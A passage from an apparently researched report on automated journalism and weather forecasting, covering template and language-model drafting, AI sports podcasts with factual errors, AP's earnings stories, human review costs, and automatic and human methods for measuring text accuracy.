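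**Rules write the draft and the model polishes it.** A template produces a correct but plain draft, such as "The Lakers' largest lead was 2 points. The Hawks won 134-132." The model might turn this into "The Lakers led by two points but lost by the same margin", which is true and reads better. It might also drop the figure or write that the Lakers "let a comfortable lead slip", which the data don't support. If the polished version fails a check, the publisher can print the template's draft instead.

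This design saves no work, because somebody still has to write and test all the templates. It makes most sense for a publisher that already has templates and whose readers complain about the style, as Lede AI's readers did. It would do harm in marine forecasts, because crews rely on consistent wording and a model might replace "by evening" with "later in the day" for variety.

For match reports and earnings stories, having code compute the facts looks like the best choice, because the calculations are easy to program and the wording is not critical. If one wrong word could endanger someone, as in a gale warning, it is probably safest to leave out the language model and use the template's draft unchanged.

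### Match reports and daily podcasts

Sports organisations now use language models in very different ways, though the services described here all cover particular matches. ESPN and Yahoo use them for the summaries mentioned earlier. In tennis, IBM's *An AI advantage for the US Open* describes written match reports and commentary on match highlights, both generated by AI for the United States Tennis Association.

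Beatline Sports, a network of podcasts with AI-generated hosts, publishes episodes even when there has been no match. Defector's *There's A New Disruptor Throwing Terrible AI Slop At Sports Fans* (2026) reports that the network started around 20 August 2026 and releases a short episode every day for each team in eight professional leagues, more than 300 in all, plus college sport. An account in the name of its founder, Ibnul Jaif Farabi, wrote that he runs it alone, with models he built himself, for about 5 cents a day. One minute of an editor's time would cost more than that.

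Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) gives a higher count of over 2,000 podcasts and more than a hundred hours of audio a day. This may include Farabi's other shows, because 300 episodes of about six minutes come to only 30 hours. The article reports 158,208 downloads for the network in 30 days, or roughly 18 per new episode if there are 300 a day.

Beatline's descriptions of its shows contain errors that are easy to check. *Beatline Nets*, credited to Harper and Jacobs, is advertised as offering "insider perspective" on the Brooklyn Nets. Its introduction mentions Kevin Durant's scoring and says that the team has made the playoffs in five of the last six seasons. Durant left Brooklyn in February 2023, and the playoff figure was right in 2024 but wrong in August 2026, when the show's episode notes described the team as "still rebuilding". The notes also give 6 October as the date of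 the season opener, but this was probably a preseason game, since the NBA season usually starts later in October.

The network's Canadian football coverage has a similar problem. Beatline Sports' *Beatline Alouettes* recommends an episode to anyone following "the Johnny Manziel saga", although Manziel's time with the Montreal team ended in 2019. A model that relies on its training text or on old articles, without a current data feed, would be expected to produce outdated facts like these. They don't prove that Beatline works this way, and at least some figures do seem to come from match data, such as the 65 completed passes by one player that *Beatline Sporting KC* presents as a bright spot for the Kansas City soccer team.

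Podnews found factual errors in almost every episode and no disclosure that AI had made the episodes. It was probably giving its impression of a sample, since the network would have released about 27,000 episodes by then. In Hunter's *Blue Jays podcasters weigh in on the wave of AI sports podcasts*, Adam Peddle, who hosts a baseball podcast, said the shows felt like "ChatGPT scripts". Hunter also noted that the shows' hosts mispronounced Toronto pitcher Louis Varland's name.

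Defector found the lack of substance more striking than the mistakes, and Beatline's episode notes support this. The notes for a Nets episode on competition for places mention "a veteran", "a young up-and-comer" and "the undrafted wing" without naming any of them. Vague sentences are hard to prove wrong, so counting errors would make the episode look better than it is. The hosts were answering questions from fans on 20 August, around the time the network launched, so it is hard to see who could have sent them.

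The Nets had no games that week, so a program that wrote only from game data would have published nothing. But Beatline had promised a daily episode, and its model still had to fill six minutes.

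## Checking reports before publication

Some faulty texts pass all checks on the data and tests of the rules, so a publisher also has to decide whether a person reads the finished text. An editor can check every text or only those that a program flags, or the publisher can release everything unread. According to Reiter's book *Natural Language Generation*, systems for doctors, accountants and engineers usually have a person check the output, because one bad text can do serious harm even if the average text is good. Texts for the general public can more easily go out unread, because an occasional mistake matters less. People already know, for example, that weather forecasts are sometimes wrong.

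### What forecasters changed in 2,728 drafts

Forecasters at Weathernews edited all 150 drafts that SumTime-Mousam generated each day. A forecaster first corrected the weather model's predictions, using satellite maps and experience, and then ran the program. If the draft revealed something odd in the data, the forecaster corrected the data and ran the program again. The forecaster then edited the text and sent it to the customer.

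The Aberdeen group compared drafts with published versions for 2,728 forecasts from the summer of 2003, about a million words. Weathernews had not saved the drafts, so the group recreated them by running the program again on the corrected data. Software cut both versions into phrases, one for each point in time, and paired them up. One wind statement came out like this:

| Draft | Published forecast |
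|---|---|
| SW 20-25 | SW 22-27 |
| backing SSW 28-33 by midday | (deleted) |
| then gradually increasing 34-39 by midnight | gradually increasing SSW 34-39 |

The software found five changes here, but the forecaster had made only three decisions. The other two changes followed from removing the middle phrase, because "then" no longer made sense and "SSW" had to move to the last phrase. One of the three decisions, dropping "by midnight", was a matter of taste, since forecasters disagreed about whether to state the end of the period.

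Forecasters left 60 percent of the 73,041 phrases exactly as the program wrote them and changed 30 percent. The comparison software could not match the other 10 percent to a corresponding phrase. The changed phrases contained 54,919 separate edits.

| Type of edit | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Words added or deleted | 35,874 | 65% |
| Wind speeds, directions and other data replaced | 10,781 | 20% |
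| Other words replaced | 8,264 | 15% |

Phrases that could not be matched between the program's draft and the forecaster's edited version were the best evidence of real faults, because they usually meant that the forecaster had rejected the program's choice of facts. On 14 July 2003, for example, the predicted wind stayed close to 12 knots all day, apart from a lull in the afternoon. The program wrote "gradually easing 10 or less by mid afternoon then increasing 11-16 by midnight". The forecaster changed this to "decreasing 10 or less for a time later", which is shorter and makes it clear to the crew that the wind is steady with a brief lull. The program also used "then" too often, and forecasters were right to replace it.

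Many other edits reflected personal taste. The program always wrote "easing" for a falling wind. Most forecasters accepted this, but three usually changed it to "decreasing". Individual forecasters edited between 4 and 93 percent of phrases. The one who edited 93 percent was among the most experienced and took pride in well-made forecasts. An error rate calculated from these edits would therefore have depended heavily on who was on duty.

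The group had expected forecasters to correct only clear mistakes, and it warned others against assuming this. It could measure how much work the drafts caused and see that the program's main weakness was choosing which words to leave out. But it could not tell which edits fixed real faults without asking the forecasters why they had made them. It recommended having all the editors correct the same few texts before such a study, to reveal their individual habits. In his book, Reiter adds that editors need clear guidelines on what to fix, and ideally training.

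Some of the edits may have made the forecasts worse. In early results from another of the group's experiments, readers made fewer mistakes on comprehension questions when a text combined a human forecaster's content with the program's words. If that result held up, the forecasters helped the rig crews by changing the facts, but not by swapping "easing" for "decreasing", which brought back the inconsistent wording that the program was supposed to remove.

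Editing the text also left some errors in the data. Some forecasters who disagreed with a predicted wind speed changed it only in the draft, so the company's data file kept the old figure. Environment Canada avoids this by correcting the data and leaving the text alone.

Even with all these edits, the drafts seem to have saved work. The group counted each added or replaced word as five units of effort and each deleted word as one. On that scale, editing a draft took 15 percent of the effort of writing the forecast from scratch. This is a rough estimate because nobody timed the forecasters, and it leaves out the time they spent reading. Since deleting is quicker than typing, the group concluded that a program should include a doubtful phrase and let the editor remove it. Sripada and colleagues add that the biggest maintenance job in the first year was adapting the program to changes in data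 formats.

### How AP stopped reading its earnings stories

The Associated Press also checked every story at first but stopped after about three months. Lou Ferrara had started testing automation in December 2012, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. When the first automated earnings stories appeared in July 2014, Ferrara told Beaujon (2014) that people had checked all of them. Some needed no changes, and others had a few "bugs".

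Five reporters on the project compared the drafts with the companies' press releases and checked everything from spelling to calculations. The Verge's *AP’s ‘robot journalists’ are writing their own stories now* reports that AP logged the errors and sent them to Automated Insights, which adjusted the software. In an interview with White, Philana Patterson said the tests had turned up "a fair number of errors" and that AP had worked with both suppliers to prevent them from happening again.

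In October 2014 the stories began to go straight to the wire. By early 2015 AP was publishing about 3,000 a quarter, up from 300, and Ferrara later expected 4,700 by the end of that year.

AP gave some companies more attention than others. According to The Verge, it kept ten out of the system, including Citigroup and Wells Fargo, because their results needed more nuance. For 120 others, such as Apple and Google, a reporter updated the automated story or wrote a separate one. Staff watched another 180 to see whether they needed a follow-up. These 300 roughly match the number of stories AP used to write by hand. The other 2,700 or so were about companies AP had not covered before, and no journalist routinely read those stories before publication.

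### Who says there were fewer errors

Patterson told White that AP had "far fewer errors" than when its staff wrote the stories. Automated Insights' *Automation Helps AP Publish 10 Times More Earnings Stories* (2015), a press release from the same month, made the claim in almost the same words. Poynter (2015) repeated it, citing the press release, and Talking Biz News reprinted Patterson's answer. The claim therefore came from only two organisations, both of which had an interest in the project's success.

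None of these accounts gives any counts. The only figures are Ferrara's estimated error rates of 7 percent before automation and 1 percent after, and he did not say how many stories AP had checked or what it counted as an error. The comparison probably also makes automation look more accurate than it was, because once AP stopped reading the stories, it could count only the errors that somebody noticed, and few people read stories about tiny companies.

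The claim that automation reduced errors is still plausible, because reporters had been doing the calculations by hand. *Automated Content Production* (Diakopoulos, 2019) quotes Lisa Gibbs, AP's business editor, as saying that "robots do not make typos and they do not make math errors". It adds that automated stories go wrong in other ways, for example when data are missing or the program lacks some context. Company details also go out of date, so AP staff spent about two hours a month recording changes such as new headquarters and stock splits.

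Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016), the full version of the Tow Center guide, reports that a web search for corrected Automated Insights stories found thousands of examples. Most had minor errors, such as the wrong location for a company or the wrong end date for its quarter. The search results can't be used to calculate an error rate because they include copies published on other sites.

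Even if Ferrara's figures are right, the number of faulty stories rose from 21 a quarter (7 percent of 300) to 30 (1 percent of 3,000). A reader was less likely to find an error in any given story, but AP had more faulty stories to find and correct.

### Reading 3,000 stories to catch 24

Suppose that 1 percent of 3,000 stories are faulty, and that a reviewer spends two minutes on each story and catches 80 percent of the faulty ones. Reviewing every story would take 100 hours and catch 24 of the 30 faulty ones. If a program flags 150 stories as suspicious, including 20 of the faulty ones, reviewing only those 150 would take 5 hours and catch 16. These rates are assumptions, and a publisher would have to measure its own.

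| What the reviewer reads | Stories read | Faulty stories caught | Faulty stories published | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| One story in ten, at random | 300 | 2.4 | 27.6 | 10 |
| Flagged stories only | 150 | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| Every story | 3,000 | 24 | 6 | 100 |

Reading every story takes more than four hours of work for each faulty one caught, and still misses 6. Reading only the flagged stories takes about 19 minutes per catch. Reading the unflagged stories as well adds 95 hours and catches eight more errors, or one for every 12 hours of reading. The extra reading may be worth it for gale warnings, but few publishers would pay for it on stories about small companies.

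Reviewers can also introduce errors, for example by mistyping a number or "correcting" a figure that was right. If a reviewer introduces an error into one in every 124 correct stories, reviewing every story adds as many errors as it removes.

Checking a random tenth of the stories works well against errors that a template repeats, although it looks like the worst use of time in the table. RADAR, a British project that Diakopoulos describes, uses open data to write local versions of the same story. Four writers produce fifteen templates a week, and each template can yield 250 stories, for a total of up to 3,750. Staff check about one in ten by hand. If a bad rule causes errors in a fifth of a template's stories, a random sample of 25 will almost certainly include at least one of them, and fixing the rule corrects all 50. If a wrong figure appears in only one story, the chance of finding it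 is only 10 percent.

### Why reviewers miss errors in good drafts

The 80 percent in the calculation is unlikely to stay constant. A reviewer who reads every story in the example sees 99 good ones for each bad one and catches an error about once every four hours. After a few days, most people would probably start to skim. The editor who approved Quakebot's stories about earthquakes that had not happened seems to have trusted the program instead of checking carefully, but that is a single case.

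Better figures come from hospitals, where doctors now sign notes drafted by a language model. These drafts are based on conversations and records rather than tables, but the reviewing task is similar. In the study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors worked with such drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. This catch rate of 83 percent is close to the assumed one, but it is based on a single error.

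The review article *For the record* cites a much larger effect in notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a reduction of 88 percent. But reviewers learn to be careful when drafts are wrong so often, so this figure probably doesn't apply to a generator that is right 99 times out of 100. Omissions are especially hard to spot, according to the article.

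Doctors vary as much as the forecasters did. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one doctor to 69.3 percent for another. Doctors left 143 of the 960 notes unedited. Some of those drafts were presumably good enough to sign as they stood, but doctors may have barely looked at others, and the number of edits can't be used to tell which.

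None of these studies followed the same reviewers while the drafts improved, so they don't prove that attention falls. A publisher can test its own reviewers by mixing in drafts with known errors. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the measured detection rate is 80 percent. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which should discourage skimming. The software must keep the planted drafts from being published.

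### Choosing which stories a person sees

By 2019, AP's system could alert an editor to wild anomalies in the data, such as a 90 percent fall in a share price. AP lacked this kind of check when it published its false story about Netflix. Diakopoulos points out that deliberate tampering with the data could still get past it. A hacker who wanted to move a share price would need to change a company's earnings figure by only a few cents, enough to make it look as if the company had beaten a forecast it actually missed.

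Editors at the Norwegian News Agency went through 70 or 80 versions of the software that writes its soccer reports before publishing anything, and they decided that the program should not write about exceptional matches. This avoids embarrassing reports, but someone has to define in advance which matches count as exceptional.

Klackspark, a Swedish site that covers local soccer, alerts its reporters when the software finds something unusual in a match. After one alert about a girl who had scored ten goals, a reporter phoned her, and the resulting article was among the site's most-read that week. Such alerts can also help catch errors, because ten goals by one player could easily be a typing mistake, which a phone call would reveal.

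Reuters and Bloomberg send traders automatic headlines about company results within moments of their release. A human check would make the headlines too late to be useful, so Reuters instead runs two or three copies of some of its systems side by side, in some cases with a person as a fallback. The copies protect against a breakdown, but if they all receive the same wrong number, they will all publish it.

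### Matching numbers and names with the data

Software can compare a text with its data in a fraction of a second, so it can check every text rather than a sample. For example, AP's automated story about Apple's results of January 2015, reprinted in the *Guide to Automated Journalism*, has 14 numbers to check in about a dozen lines.

Eight of the numbers are amounts of money from the results and forecasts, such as a profit of $18.02 billion and earnings of $3.06 a share. The program can look these up directly, as long as it allows for rounding. It can also look up the closing share price of $109.14. It has to recalculate three percentages, including a 39 percent rise in the share price over a year, from older prices. The other two numbers are the 500 in "Standard & Poor's 500", which is part of a name, and the 12 in "the last 12 months".

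A program that only checks whether each number appears in the data would miss serious errors. For example, Apple earned $3.06 a share when analysts had expected $2.60, and a story that swapped the two figures would pass the check. The program therefore has to check what each number refers to, which is easy in a template, where each slot has a label, and harder in free text from a language model. The program also has to check words that make a claim without a number, such as "surpassed", which is correct only if earnings were higher than the forecast.

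Names also need to be checked against a list of the players in each game. This check would have caught the error when a language model put Frank Ntilikina in a game he didn't play in, but it would miss a report that credits one player with a teammate's points, because both names are on the list.

False alarms limit how strict such a program can be. With 14 numbers in each of 3,000 stories, it would check 42,000 numbers a quarter. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would delay as many as 42 correct stories, more than the 30 faulty ones in the earlier example. The publisher should also have somebody write the checking program separately from the generator. If both use the same faulty formula for a percentage, the check will miss the error.

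Comparing the text with the data would not have stopped the false Netflix story, or a story that gives a company's old headquarters because nobody has updated the database.

### A language model as proofreader

Chen, Heininger and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System*, tested a different kind of automatic check. They work for AX Semantics, a German company that sells software in which customers write rules to turn data into text. They added OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to look for mistakes in grammar, punctuation and spelling.

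GPT-4 reads a small sample of finished texts, for example ten match reports. For each mistake it finds, it proposes a correction and gives a reason. Every piece of text carries a code that identifies the rule behind it, so the customer can go straight to that rule and accept or reject the change. In one German report, GPT-4 proposed changing "Punktzahl" (score) to the plural.

The researchers wrote rules for basketball reports in English and had software translate them into three other languages, which introduced many mistakes. They then generated ten reports in each language and ran the check ten times.

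| Language | Sentences with mistakes | Share of faulty text found | Share of objections that were right | Revisions that improved the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86% | 92% | 94% | 59% |
| Spanish | 65% | 85% | 98% | 62% |
| German | 47% | 55% | 96% | 31% |

In German, GPT-4 missed 45 percent of the faulty text, and fewer than a third of its revisions were improvements. Most of the bad suggestions changed something that was already correct or replaced it with something inaccurate, so Chen and colleagues want a person to approve every change.

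The table may make the system look better than it is, because the faulty sentences were identified by a second request to GPT-4 rather than by a person. If the model doesn't recognise a certain mistake, it will miss it both when proofreading and when judging, and the mistake won't appear in the figures. The researchers acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed. They used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and current models would probably do better.

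GPT-4's objections in the German test were mostly correct, largely because almost half of all sentences had mistakes. It also objected to roughly 2 percent of the correct sentences, which would matter more in a finished product, where perhaps one sentence in a hundred is faulty. At the same rates, GPT-4 would find five or six of the ten faulty sentences in a thousand and object to about 20 correct ones, so nearly four out of five objections would be wrong. The check therefore seems most useful while people are still building or translating the rules.

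This proofreader also checks only the language. It could approve a grammatically perfect German report that named the wrong team as the winner, because its instructions don't include comparing the text with the score.

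## Measuring how accurate the reports are

To find out how often a system is wrong, somebody has to check a sample of its texts against the facts and count the errors. A publisher's existing records are poor substitutes, because complaints cover only errors that readers notice, and the number of changes editors make depends heavily on the editor. Checking is slow, so researchers have long looked for a score that a computer can calculate instead.

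### Counting shared words

The best known is BLEU, the machine-translation score used in the comparison of ten weather generators. It compares the generated text with a reference text that a person wrote for the same data. For single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, it calculates the share in the generated text that also occurs in the reference text. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the generated text is too short.

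Suppose a forecaster wrote "strong winds will ease along the coast by midnight tonight". One program produces the same sentence with one word changed, "strong winds will increase along the coast by midnight tonight". Another produces "by midnight tonight the strong coastal winds will have eased".

| Shared with the forecaster's sentence | "will increase" (false) | "will have eased" (true) |
|---|---|---|
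| Single words | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pairs | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Triples | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Runs of four | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |

The false sentence scores far higher than the true one. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over many texts, ideally with several references for each, so a single zero matters less than it does here. But a larger sample doesn't change the fact that BLEU gives "ease" the same weight as "along", although only "ease" helps a crew decide whether to stay in harbour.

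Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, tested whether such scores match readers' opinions. They used the test in which 14 readers scored the language of Belz's forecasts. The readers saw the weather data and rated wind statements from seven sources for accuracy and clarity. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts from the same data.

| Source of the text | Readers' accuracy rating | BLEU |
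|---|---|---|
| SumTime-Mousam | 5.07 | 0.187 |
| Template, from a forecaster's flowchart | 4.46 | 0.106 |
| Belz: likeliest rule at each step | 4.32 | 0.244 |
| Human forecasters | 4.11 | 0.227 |
| Forecasters' facts in SumTime-Mousam's words | 3.96 | 0.281 |
| Belz: random choice, weighted by probability | 3.89 | 0.221 |
| Belz: random choice, no learning | 3.79 | 0.162 |

SumTime-Mousam ranked first for accuracy and fifth on BLEU, while the version with the forecasters' facts ranked fifth for accuracy and first on BLEU. Over all seven sources, the correlation between BLEU and the accuracy ratings was −0.28, where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The other four scores were also slightly negatively correlated with accuracy. None of these correlations was statistically significant, so the results don't show that texts with high scores are less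 accurate, but they give no evidence that such texts are more accurate.

The scores matched clarity ratings better. BLEU's correlation with those ratings was 0.58, and it rose to 0.86 when Reiter and Belz compared only texts that reported the same facts. This makes sense because a program that chooses different facts than the reference writer did loses points even when readers prefer its choice. BLEU may therefore help a developer who is changing only the wording.

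Readers seem to care more about accuracy than ease of reading. In the 2005 test of SumTime-Mousam, when readers found one forecast more accurate and the other easier to read, they called the more accurate one more appropriate overall in 55 percent of cases and the easier one in 18 percent.

Seven sources is a small sample for a correlation, and Reiter and Belz say that none of their correlations would pass the strictest statistical tests. They also compared the scores only with readers' opinions. They would have preferred to measure how well people act on the texts, but that is expensive. The BT-45 trial with doctors and nurses cost about £20,000 and took six months, and the trial of the letters to smokers cost £75,000.

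### Marking every error by hand

Thomson and Reiter designed a slower but much more reliable method, in which people mark each error in a text. They intended it as a standard for testing cheaper methods.

Measuring accuracy first requires a definition of an error. In one method, annotators mark whatever is false in the real world, whether or not the input data support it. If a program invents a team's next opponent and happens to be right, that doesn't count as an error, but a wrong figure copied correctly from the data does. This suits publishers, because readers don't care where a mistake came from. Developers do need to know, and can find out by checking each marked error against the data.

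Next, the annotators mark the exact words that are wrong and give each error a category. The examples below come from a text that Thomson and Reiter pieced together for illustration, about the Memphis Grizzlies beating the Phoenix Suns. The last column gives the number of errors in 21 real stories by three neural networks.

| Category | Example | Errors in 21 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Number | a first half won 59-42 that the Grizzlies really lost 46-52 | 184 |
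| Name, including places and days | "Monday" for a game on Wednesday | 105 |
| Word | a "strong" first half for a team that was behind | 80 |
| Context | a Suns player who "added 15 points" straight after a sentence about the Grizzlies' scoring | 19 |
| Not checkable | a player's average so far that season | 6 |
| Other | nonsense | 3 |

The sentence with the context error is literally true, since the player did score 15 points, but readers would think he played for the Grizzlies. For another 21 errors, no category was chosen by a majority of the annotators, which brings the total to 418 errors, or about 20 per story.

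Some false sentences can be corrected in more than one way. If a story credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds, an annotator could correct the name or both numbers. The rule is to choose the smallest correction, so this counts as one error. Without this rule, two careful annotators could count different numbers of errors in the same sentence.

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, candidates had to find at least 70 percent of the known errors in a test story. Of the 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four failed and four passed. One of those who passed dropped out, and the other three marked the errors in all 21 stories for $8 per story, or roughly $20 an hour.

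The researchers then merged the three sets of marks by majority vote. They had tried five annotators per story, but that cost more and changed little. Annotating a story of about 300 words costs around $30, including Amazon's fees, and takes half an hour of a researcher's time.

The annotators' agreement on the type of error was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors but on only 29 of the 80 word errors, because people can reasonably differ about whether a player "led" his team. The most common disagreement was over an error that two annotators marked and the third did not, and the researchers attributed most of these cases to oversight. They counted 117 of them, so each annotator missed about 9 percent of the errors on average. The annotators were basketball fans who had passed a test and were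 paid to find mistakes, so an editor who reads alone and expects the story to be correct would probably miss more.

### Software that looks for the errors

Thomson and Reiter used the marked stories to test the automatic check that researchers had been using to score neural networks that write basketball stories. The check found 34 percent of the wrong numbers and 39 percent of the wrong names. It could not find any other type of error.

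In *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) then invited other research teams to build something better. The same three annotators marked 90 stories. The teams received 60 to develop their methods, and the organisers kept the other 30, which contained 622 errors, for the test.

| Entry | Share of the errors found | Share of its objections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, software and one person | 84% | 88% |
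| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, software only | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% |

The best fully automatic entry, from Charles and Pompeu Fabra universities, used a rule-based program to write plain, correct sentences from the game data. For each sentence in the story, the software picked the most similar of these, and a language model trained on marked errors compared them with the story's sentence. The system found more than three quarters of the wrong numbers and names and about half of the wrong words. It found no context errors because it checked one sentence at a time.

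Laval got its better result by having software highlight suspicious words and a single annotator decide which were errors. This was much quicker than the full method and came closest to matching it.

Every automatic entry missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 were simple, such as a statistic credited to the wrong player. Another 26 were comparisons between the teams, including a claim that the Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". In 14 cases the story called someone the "only other" player to reach a certain total, which is true only if the story has already mentioned every other player who did. Thomson and Reiter point out that such errors could become a larger share of the total as generators stop making the simple ones.

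An automatic count can also be roughly right because missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out. The figures for the best automatic entry imply that it found about 430 of the 622 errors and raised about 140 false alarms, for a total of roughly 570. The 30 stories therefore averaged between four and five false alarms each. If that rate held for better texts, the software would report several errors in a story that had none.

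Marking errors by type also helps a developer see what to fix. In the 60 development stories, 128 errors were wrong days of the week, and wrong names were concentrated in the last sentence, where the networks guessed at the next game. There were also 23 mistaken uses of "double-double" (ten or more in exactly two of five statistics), which a few lines of code could check.

### Trough or ridge, and where

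Weather texts need a different check, because a forecast can name the right kind of weather in the wrong place. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service write Area Forecast Discussions, which explain in detail the weather expected in their part of the country. In *SynopticBench*, Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026) paired 1,367,041 of these discussions, from 117 offices, with maps from the computer forecasts issued at about the same time. They then asked language models that accept images to write discussions from the maps.

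The SPACE measure compares which phenomena are mentioned and where. The main test used pressure systems. The software looks for "high pressure" or "ridge" (an elongated area of high pressure), and for "low pressure" or "trough" (an elongated area of low pressure), and links each to the place that follows it in the sentence. It uses a tree of place names to recognize that the Rockies and Colorado are related.

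Suppose the forecaster's text mentions a ridge over Colorado and a trough over Florida, while the model's text mentions a ridge over the Rockies and a trough over Washington state. Only the ridges match, so two of the four systems have a counterpart and coverage is 0.5. SPACE multiplies this by a second number, which is 1 when the matched systems have the same mix of highs and lows in both texts. Both matched ridges are highs, so the score is 0.5.

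In one test case, the forecaster in Columbia, South Carolina, wrote about a ridge, while the model wrote about a trough over the southeastern United States. The model's text scored 0 on SPACE, but its scores on the usual text measures weren't clearly different from those for a case the model had got right.

The researchers also scored a "climatology" baseline, which ignores the forecast and uses a real discussion picked at random from the same office and the same month in an earlier year. The table gives SPACE scores for the area around one office and for all the offices together, followed by two other scores. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. For the LLM judge score, a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each text against the forecaster's.

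| Writer | SPACE, one office | SPACE, all offices | ROUGE-L | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old discussion, same place and month | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the discussions | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

No model beat the old discussions over the whole country, but all four models that the researchers had trained beat them around individual offices. A discussion from an earlier July has a good chance of naming the right pressure systems because weather follows the seasons. Without this baseline, Gemini's 0.67 would have looked respectable. UVA Environmental Institute's *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' university, adds that the models were better at telling high pressure from low than at locating the system.

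The result is limited in scope. For warm and cold fronts, one trained model scored 0.47 over the whole country against 0.40 for the old discussions, although Higgins and colleagues consider that test less reliable because their maps averaged two days of weather. The models they trained were small, and newer ones may do better.

Like WeatherSyn's training, SPACE rewards agreement with the forecaster rather than with the actual weather. It also covers one kind of phenomenon at a time. In the South Carolina case, the model's score did not drop when it mentioned an inch of snow, a detail that could not have come from the map.

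The LLM judge gave Gemini 3.1 Pro by far its highest grade. The scores alone can't show whether Gemini's texts were better in ways that SPACE doesn't cover or whether the judge, an older model from the same company, favoured a familiar style.

### Language models as annotators

An LLM can also mark each error in a text, as Thomson and Reiter's annotators did. GPT-5.1 marked the errors for the recent counts on weather reports and ice hockey summaries. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with paid annotators who had passed a qualifying test, using 1,200 generated texts about weather, phones and football.

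The models were far cheaper than the people. OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60 per thousand texts and took about 22 seconds per text, compared with $500 and about 129 seconds for the people. The strongest models agreed with the people about as well as two people agreed with each other. That agreement was low, so Kasner and colleagues themselves checked a sample of the marks.

They judged 49.5 percent of the models' marks correct, in a sample that also included a separate task on propaganda. On the generated texts alone, they judged 49 of the people's 108 marks correct, or 45 percent. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong category, and 31 were simply wrong.

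The models often marked acceptable wording as an error, for example a rounded number. Sometimes they misread the data, as when one listed wind speeds as missing although the data included them. Occasionally a model marked a phrase as an error but described it as accurate in the accompanying explanation.

These annotators did much worse than the basketball fans. One likely reason is that the old networks' stories were full of blatant errors, while newer texts contain fewer and subtler ones. The three people who checked Song and colleagues' texts agreed well on incorrect facts (0.81, on a scale similar to the earlier one), but their agreement on "misleading" and "not checkable" statements was far lower and in places worse than chance. An error rate that includes those two categories therefore depends a good deal on who marked the errors.

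Language models also miss some kinds of unsupported statement more often than others. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models from 2024 to find statements in news summaries that the source article did not support. The best model found 67 percent of them, and 66 percent of the statements it flagged were in fact unsupported. The models most often missed statements that were true but absent from the source. For example, if an article said that a Japanese spacecraft had landed on an asteroid without naming it, and the summary named the asteroid correctly, the models tended not to flag the name. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88 percent of them.

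The model apparently checked the summary against what it had learned in training as well as against the article. If such a model judged a match report, it might not flag a correct remark about a famous player's career that isn't in the data. It would then underestimate how often the generator goes beyond its data, which is dangerous because similar remarks about less famous players may be wrong.

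People found more errors with a model's help than alone. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a model suggest further errors and people confirm them, the number of known errors rose by 31 percent. Of 500 summaries in which earlier annotators had found no errors, 128 contained at least one.

Models and people can also differ in how many errors they mark. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of texts, and GPT-4o marked 258. Asking the models to be more lenient led them to mark even more errors.

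If a judge's mistakes are predictable, a publisher can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a sample of texts that people have labelled. The sample shows how often the judge passes a text that really is correct (its sensitivity) and how often it rejects one that really is faulty (its specificity). The true share of correct texts is then

(share the judge passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

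A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 90 percent of correct texts and 30 percent of faulty ones. If 95 percent of a generator's texts are correct, the judge passes 87 percent of all its texts. Taking that figure at face value would put the share of faulty texts at 13 percent instead of 5. The formula recovers the true share of correct texts, (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.95.

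The correction works badly for a generator that is nearly always right. If one text in a thousand is faulty, the same judge rejects about 10 percent of all texts, nearly all of them wrongly. If the labelled sample gave a sensitivity of 0.91 instead of 0.90, the formula would estimate that 1.7 percent of texts are faulty, 17 times the true figure. Having people check each rejection is safer.

Comparing two generators is harder still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction estimated on one system's texts may not hold for another's. For instance, the judge may score fluent prose more leniently than plain template text. A weaker judge can also exaggerate a difference, as happened in the study of language models that were given false facts.

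### How many clean texts are enough

If a publisher checks a sample of texts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. For example, if one text in a thousand is faulty, a randomly chosen text has a 0.999 chance of being clean, so the chance that 3,000 in a row are clean is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent.

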